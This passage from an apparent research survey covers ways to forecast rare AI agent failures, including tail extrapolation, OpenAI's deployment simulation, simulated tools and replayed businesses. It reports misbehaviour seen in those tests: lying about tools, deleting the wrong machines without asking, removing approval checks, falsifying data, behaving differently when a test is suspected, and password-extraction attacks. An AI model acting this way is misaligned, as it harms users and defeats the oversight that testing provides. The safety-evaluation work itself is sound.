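| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

Fitting only the tail clearly works better than fitting the whole distribution, since most queries provide little information about the worst ones. Its absolute accuracy is mixed. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, but across all test and target sizes the figure was 72%. For the average error to be 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger test sets helped considerably. Forecasts that are too low give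 false reassurance, and the fitted tail produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The forecasts for misaligned actions were less accurate in the cases where a developer most needs them. The average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. In the tests where no system prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Choosing a multiple-choice answer is also different from acting on it.

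An agent's failure rarely consists of one known sentence, so the most relevant experiment is a smaller one that counted answers containing a keyword. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test was also the worst in deployment gave an error of about a factor of 3.

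However, counting failures can create a misleading tail. If 1,000 pages all had exactly a 0.1% chance of causing a bad order and a tester ran the agent 100 times on each, about five pages would show two or more bad orders. Those pages would appear at least twenty times as dangerous as they are, and the fitted line would partly reflect chance. More runs on the worst-looking pages would correct this, and Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries unlikely to be among the top ten. Importance sampling could also help. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70% fairly accurately, although rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

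In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that Jones and colleagues' method offers no guarantee. They also say that it accounts for randomness in the choice of prompt but not in the model's sampling. This isn't quite fair, because an elicitation probability measures the model's sampling. Their own method searches for harmful answers to one prompt and adds up their exact probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the risk, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

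### Using forecasts to plan red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Jones and colleagues imagined a red team with a fixed budget choosing between two models to write its attack queries. Claude 3.5 Haiku could write many, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write fewer because each of its queries cost 10 to 100 times as much. The team would try 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, then use the results to forecast which model would find the more dangerous query with the full budget.

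The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. The gain is small, but in many settings the two models did about equally well, so the choice hardly mattered. Where their results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could use the same approach to decide whether to spend a testing budget on many simple supplier pages or a few elaborate ones.

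### When the tail is not a straight line

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why these forecasts go wrong. Jones and colleagues argue that the line should be straight whenever the maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution is a counterexample, because the maximum of many draws from it tends towards a Gumbel but the logarithm of its tail keeps bending downwards.

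The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong shape. For each distribution, we draw a line through the level that 1 draw in 100 exceeds and the level that 1 in 1,000 exceeds, then extend it to 1 in 100,000.

| Distribution | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Line's forecast for 1 in 100,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
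| Heavy tail (Pareto, $S = x^{-2}$) | 10 | 31.6 | 74.9 | 316 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 |

The line is too high for the normal distribution and far too low for the heavy-tailed one, and it predicts an impossible value for the last.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found an error that remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. Random scatter among the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, so forecasts are too high on average, and the excess grows the further they extrapolate. In the printer example, which goes from 1,000 pages to 100,000, correcting for the average excess would lower the forecast from 13% to about 7%. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, and this error is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too high more often than too low.

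To examine real tails, Schwarzer and Niekum analysed replies from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with AI models. They measured the replies' length, toxicity, chance of beginning with an offensive word, and average surprise per token, as measured by a small model. When they used 5,000 conversations to forecast the maximum among 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for all four measures. Three of the tails seemed to approach a ceiling. The forecasts were too low for a fifth measure, the total surprise over a whole reply. Agents' losses also add up over a run, so forecasts of them may be too low as well, but the individual forecasts in this study varied enormously.

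Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of queries at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but a slight bend in the trend that is harmless when extrapolating tenfold can cause a large error when extrapolating a millionfold. They also assumed that future queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, but users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model.

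### A failure mechanism that is missing from the data

A more serious problem occurs when a second, rarer mechanism causes failures. Suppose that the printer agent also buys gloves, and that one supplier page in 20,000 has such a confusing layout that in 90% of runs the agent mistakes a case of 1,000 for a box of 100 and orders far too many. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of such pages, the chance that $m$ test pages include none of them and $n$ pages in use include at least one is

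$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]$$

With 1,000 test pages and 100,000 pages in use, this is about 94%. The ten highest test scores would then be the same as if no supplier sold gloves by the case. If they matched the earlier example, the forecast for the worst page would still be 13%, but the agent would probably encounter about five pages with a 90% chance of a bad order.

A better curve wouldn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a generalised Pareto fit, which allows for heavy tails, also cannot account for a mechanism that is absent from the test. Real lakes have the same problem. Many have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, so someone who measured only the water above it would predict the wrong temperature below. A commenter on *Forecasting extreme outcomes* uses Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed after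 four years, to show that a system can behave normally most of the time until a different mechanism takes over.

The rule of three still applies to mechanisms that nobody has seen, so 1,000 test pages can't exclude a mechanism that affects nearly 300 of the 100,000 pages in use. The tester would need about 60,000 pages for a 95% chance of including at least one of the confusing glove pages. Extrapolation therefore reduces the testing needed only when the data already contain some evidence of the mechanism.

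A tester can improve the odds by collecting pages with unusual pack sizes, currencies and units, and fitting a separate tail to each group. To combine the groups into one forecast, the tester then needs to know how common each kind of page is in deployment. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that a search for the worst possible prompt may find failures too rare to matter, and may miss others because it covers the wrong prompts.

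### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum try to reduce forecast error by training the model itself. They randomly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the small set to forecast the worst failures in the large one, and train the model to reduce the error in that forecast. At first, this often made models more predictable but worse, because a model can also match a forecast that is too high by failing more. They therefore blocked any part of the training signal that would increase the risk on a task.

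In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, but about 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal it. The test sets had 44 prompts and the deployment sets 891, so the optimised attacks were usually missing from the first and present in the second. On passwords not used in training, one method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced it by a factor of less than 20. Both methods made leaks extremely unlikely, but direct training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations more than 100 times as much.

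The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, a larger model, partly because the original forecasts were already more accurate. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 1.4 in three training runs. In another experiment, a small neural network had to cross an 8×8 grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The network's worst result improved by a factor of 3.5. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with direct training. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised the factor to 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

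In both experiments, the training tasks included the rare kind of failure. The model learned to handle new passwords and new layouts, but it did not learn to handle a kind of attack or trap that was missing from its training. A developer who doesn't know that some suppliers sell gloves by the case has no reason to put pages with case listings in the training set.

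## Replaying real use and simulating the agent's tools

Extrapolating from a test set fails when the test set lacks an important kind of input, such as the supplier page that sells gloves by the case. A company with an agent already in use can get better inputs from its records. It can run the new version in situations that real users created and count what goes wrong.

OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT and with its employees' coding agents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

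### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the prefix (the conversation up to and including that message) and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
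4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour and counts the cases. If 25 of 100,000 responses contain hate speech, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

For misbehaviour $c$, new model $X$ and old model $Y$, the forecast estimates

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\, q_c(h)$$

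where $D_Y(h)$ is how often prefix $h$ came up while people used the old model, and $q_c(h)$ is the chance that the new model's next response to it contains the misbehaviour. The true rate after release is the same sum with $D_X$, the inputs that the new model will receive, in place of $D_Y$. Nobody has to guess which inputs are dangerous, but the forecast will be off if people use the new model differently.

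Suppose a company replays each of 50,000 recorded purchasing requests with a new agent in a simulated shop, and five of the replays end in an absurd order. The forecast is one absurd order per 10,000 requests, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,300.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the later check, so a close match doesn't show that the graders are right. If a grader misses half of all absurd orders, the company could perfectly forecast the rate it detects and still have twice as many absurd orders as it thinks. Some of OpenAI's graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false.

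### Forecasts for three ChatGPT models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 and three successors, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with file attachments. Their 20 categories of misbehaviour included sexual content, encouraging delusions and lying about tools.

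They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. That test covered only nine of the categories. The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the challenging prompts did. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in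 eight and the challenging prompts in nine.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error is a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, but even a poor forecast would correlate strongly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

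The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
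| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Chance can't explain the error, because 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases at the true rate, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

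The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming its rates would match the previous model's. They scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, and most of the loss in score came from the forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues report that they registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate method look worse than it was. They also corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates. Deployment simulation still beat the corrected estimates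 in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the results.

Deployment simulation predicted rates more accurately than the previous-rate method in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is partly a result of how the categories are divided, since the old rate is always wrong by at least that factor in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change. Still, GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. For now, the simulation is probably most useful as a warning of large changes.

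Replaying real use can also uncover new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and according to a later reconstruction, the automated audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Errors from the environment and from changing use

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. They could then split the error of a forecast into two factors:

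$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor compares the same model in the simulation and in the real product, on the same kind of inputs, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The second compares new prefixes with old ones in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of changes in use.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment alone must have caused an error of at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

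OpenAI now reports this kind of error with its forecasts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a simulation of the released GPT-5.5 was off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. To forecast changes, OpenAI therefore compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulation produces half as many cases as real use for both models, the ratio between the models is still correct. The comparison doesn't correct an error that affects one model more than the other, for example because only the new model often uses a tool that the simulation reproduces badly.

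The fifth step, checking the forecast, was also difficult. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but changed its simulation so much afterwards that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates.

Changes in use caused smaller errors in these tests, but they are harder to fix. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, although a longer period would cover more seasonal variation. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI had already warned that such estimates reflect a particular point in time.

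A new product can also attract requests that the old one never received. If an old purchasing agent could only buy office supplies, its records contain no requests for machinery, and replaying them can't show how a new agent would handle one. In a 2026 talk, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described a similar problem at the company's Stockholm café. When his team asked the agent to justify the opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing outside them, even though it had never been open at other times.

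Developers without their own records can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. Outside researchers can therefore use WildChat as a rough check on a company's models, but it may be a poor guide to agents because it contains ordinary chats from ChatGPT users in 2023 and 2024.

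### Why an agent is harder to replay

A chatbot's response depends mostly on the conversation so far, which is easy to save, but an agent's next action can depend on hundreds of tool replies. Suppose a company replays last month's request for 2 printers with a new agent. When the agent checks the stock and the supplier's price, both have changed. If it then places an order, it could actually buy 200 printers instead of 2. Connecting an untested agent to live systems therefore risks causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

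One solution is to have a second language model generate the tools' replies. In 2023 Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which does this to identify the risks of agents. The tester doesn't have to build a working bank or online shop, and a dangerous action has no real effect. However, the generated replies may differ from what a real tool would return. If the second model produces a clear product page where the real one is confusing, the test won't show that the agent could misread the real page.

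Williams and colleagues tried to make such replies more realistic. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, choosing tasks for which they could restore the exact state of the code. GPT-5.5 was the new model, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four kinds of help:

- It could read the original trajectory. If the new agent made the same tool call as the old one, it received the same reply, including any temporary error.
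- It had a copy of the code from the time of the task and could run commands in it.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations.
- It could read from network services but could not change anything in them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of a task in random order and asked it to judge which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds.

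This is a large improvement, but it shows only that one judge could not tell the difference. A simulation can look realistic and still produce the wrong failure rate. The better evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real work, although OpenAI describes the rates as similar only "just about, within error bars".

The original trajectory also helps least when the new agent does something different from the old one. If the old agent ordered 2 printers and the new one tries to order 200, the trajectory contains no reply to that order. The simulator has to make one up, and the supplier might accept the order, report that it has only 40 in stock, or ask for confirmation. These unusual runs matter most, and the simulator's guess could determine whether they end in a disaster.

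### Two forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI has since used simulated tools before two releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. It then monitored employees' real use and found an increase of similar size. The check was not entirely independent, because some of the prefixes came from employees who were already using an early version of the new model.

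One incident in real use resembles a misdirected bulk order. A user gave the agent permission to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks. GPT-6 Astra took 34 actions at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the cases are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. In one of the 34, the user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks and merge the changes when they were ready. The agent gave the helper every available permission in its chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

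These forecasts are of little use for predicting purchases, because the original tasks were coding work. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in workplace scenarios designed to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar options. The model made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% when its instructions listed the actions that need a user's approval. Neither figure is an estimate of how often customers will see an unauthorised purchase, because the tests are deliberately much harder than ordinary work. To forecast that, a developer would need records of real purchasing tasks.

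### Simulated customers at a Brazilian bank

Replaying a prefix works well for a single response, but customer-service conversations are long, and each answer affects what the customer says next. Nubank, a bank with about 140 million customers, simulates the customers as well as the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank uses a commercial simulator, Snowglobe, to test agents that help customers with their bank cards. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Snowglobe.

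A test of the Snowglobe simulator compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four released versions of an agent. An automatic judge scored both sets for faults such as mishandling a request for a new card. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. This is weak evidence because, with only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time. The quality of the simulator matters, though. A simpler one, in which a language model played the customer without Snowglobe's planning, ranked the best version last.

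The simulated customers were too talkative. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote at most 50 words in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Staff who knew the agent well could tell whether a conversation was real 77% of the time. A real customer who types only "card didn't come" may confuse an agent that handles a polite, complete explanation well.

Nubank uses simulation to choose which versions of an agent to try on real customers, so it doesn't need the simulated failure rates to be exact. In simulation, the fifth version of a new card agent unnecessarily transferred customers to human staff in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. In a live test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the bank's older, more limited one. The live test didn't compare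 the new agent with its own first version, so it doesn't confirm the improvement seen in simulation.

Alcobaça and colleagues then simulated more than 16,000 conversations to compare 29 combinations of models and settings. The combination they chose failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. They therefore improved its instructions before testing it live. In the live test, the share of customers who solved their problem without human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

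The simulation stops where the agent calls a tool that changes something. It therefore doesn't test the bank's systems, their delays, changes that persist between conversations, or the side effects of an action. These can turn a small mistake into a serious one. Suppose a supplier's website accepts an order but responds so slowly that the agent assumes the order failed and places it again. If the simulated tools always respond promptly, the agent won't place the duplicate order during testing.

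### Copying a live business

Andon Labs has a method for investigating a failure after it happens. In June 2026, a radio station run by a Gemini agent played "Erika", a song closely associated with the Nazi-era German army, because a listener requested it. To find out how often this would happen, the company copied the station, with the agent's whole history, and simulated events from the request onwards, since it could not run a thousand real stations.

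It repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Petersson reported large differences in his talk.

| Model | Share of 25 trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Repeats like these could have helped explain the café's orders. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song in about half the trials, so if the station was running that model, the original incident was not a rare outcome. In some trials, its reasoning included the song's history and the need for care, but it still played the song.

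The two models that scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could still have very different failure rates. With no failures in 25 trials, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 11.3% on the failure rate. If Claude Opus 4.8 played the song once in ten requests on average, it would still have a 7% chance of scoring 0%. If GPT-5.5 played it once in 10,000, its chance would be almost 100%.

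More trials would narrow the range, but they would still measure only one situation. A different song, or the same request after a complaint from a listener, might produce a different rate. The prefix problem also applies here, because three of the models had to continue a history that another model had written. A station run by Claude from the start would have different notes and listeners, and perhaps different requests.

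As with the café's orders, the result also depends on where the replay starts. If a new agent tends to write itself misleading notes, a replay that starts just before an order will miss this, because it uses the old agent's notes. To catch it, the tester would have to start days earlier and simulate the suppliers, staff and customers in between. The longer the simulated period, the more the result depends on the simulation rather than real history.

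### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model realises it is being tested and behaves differently, which is called evaluation awareness. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It might have paid a real customer. A model that suspects a safety test may instead behave unusually well. For example, a purchasing agent that is careful only when it suspects a test could complete a million test runs without placing an absurd order. The rule of three would then give an upper limit on its failure rate only when it suspects a test.

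Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked to classify the finished record, calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 0.8% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The middle row covers only alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The first measure shows how easily the model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't mean that it considers the question while working. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

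Replayed conversations lack most of these clues. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations. This is some of the strongest evidence for the method.

It may not hold for agents with simulated tools. In the 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe actions. This is reassuring only if the model writes down its suspicions, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI puts more trust in another check, in which a judge mistook the simulated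 continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the falsification entirely. But the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

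An agent should be less likely to notice that it is in a simulation if it runs in a copy of a live business, because the history is real. According to Petersson, the agent can't possibly tell during the first few exchanges that it is in a copy. In a demonstration, he asked a copy of the agent from his team's San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it ran a very real store. This is only one answer from one agent, and an agent has more chances to notice something strange as the simulated part gets longer.

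### Failures too rare for the records

Even a perfectly realistic replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it, but a company that handles 100 million conversations a year should expect about ten such failures annually. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

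New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that to be found, because the audit has to detect them. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. If so, the result rules out new kinds that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, since a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and almost never fewer than ten times.

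The samples are smaller for agents. In the 54,218 coding tasks, neither model took an action at the highest severity level, which requires the action to be part of a broader harmful plan. If the monitor catches every case, the rule of three excludes rates above about 1 in 18,000 for similar tasks, with 95% confidence.

Williams and colleagues suggest choosing risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. The developer must know which conversations are risky, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may still fail when a new model has abilities that old conversations don't bring out.
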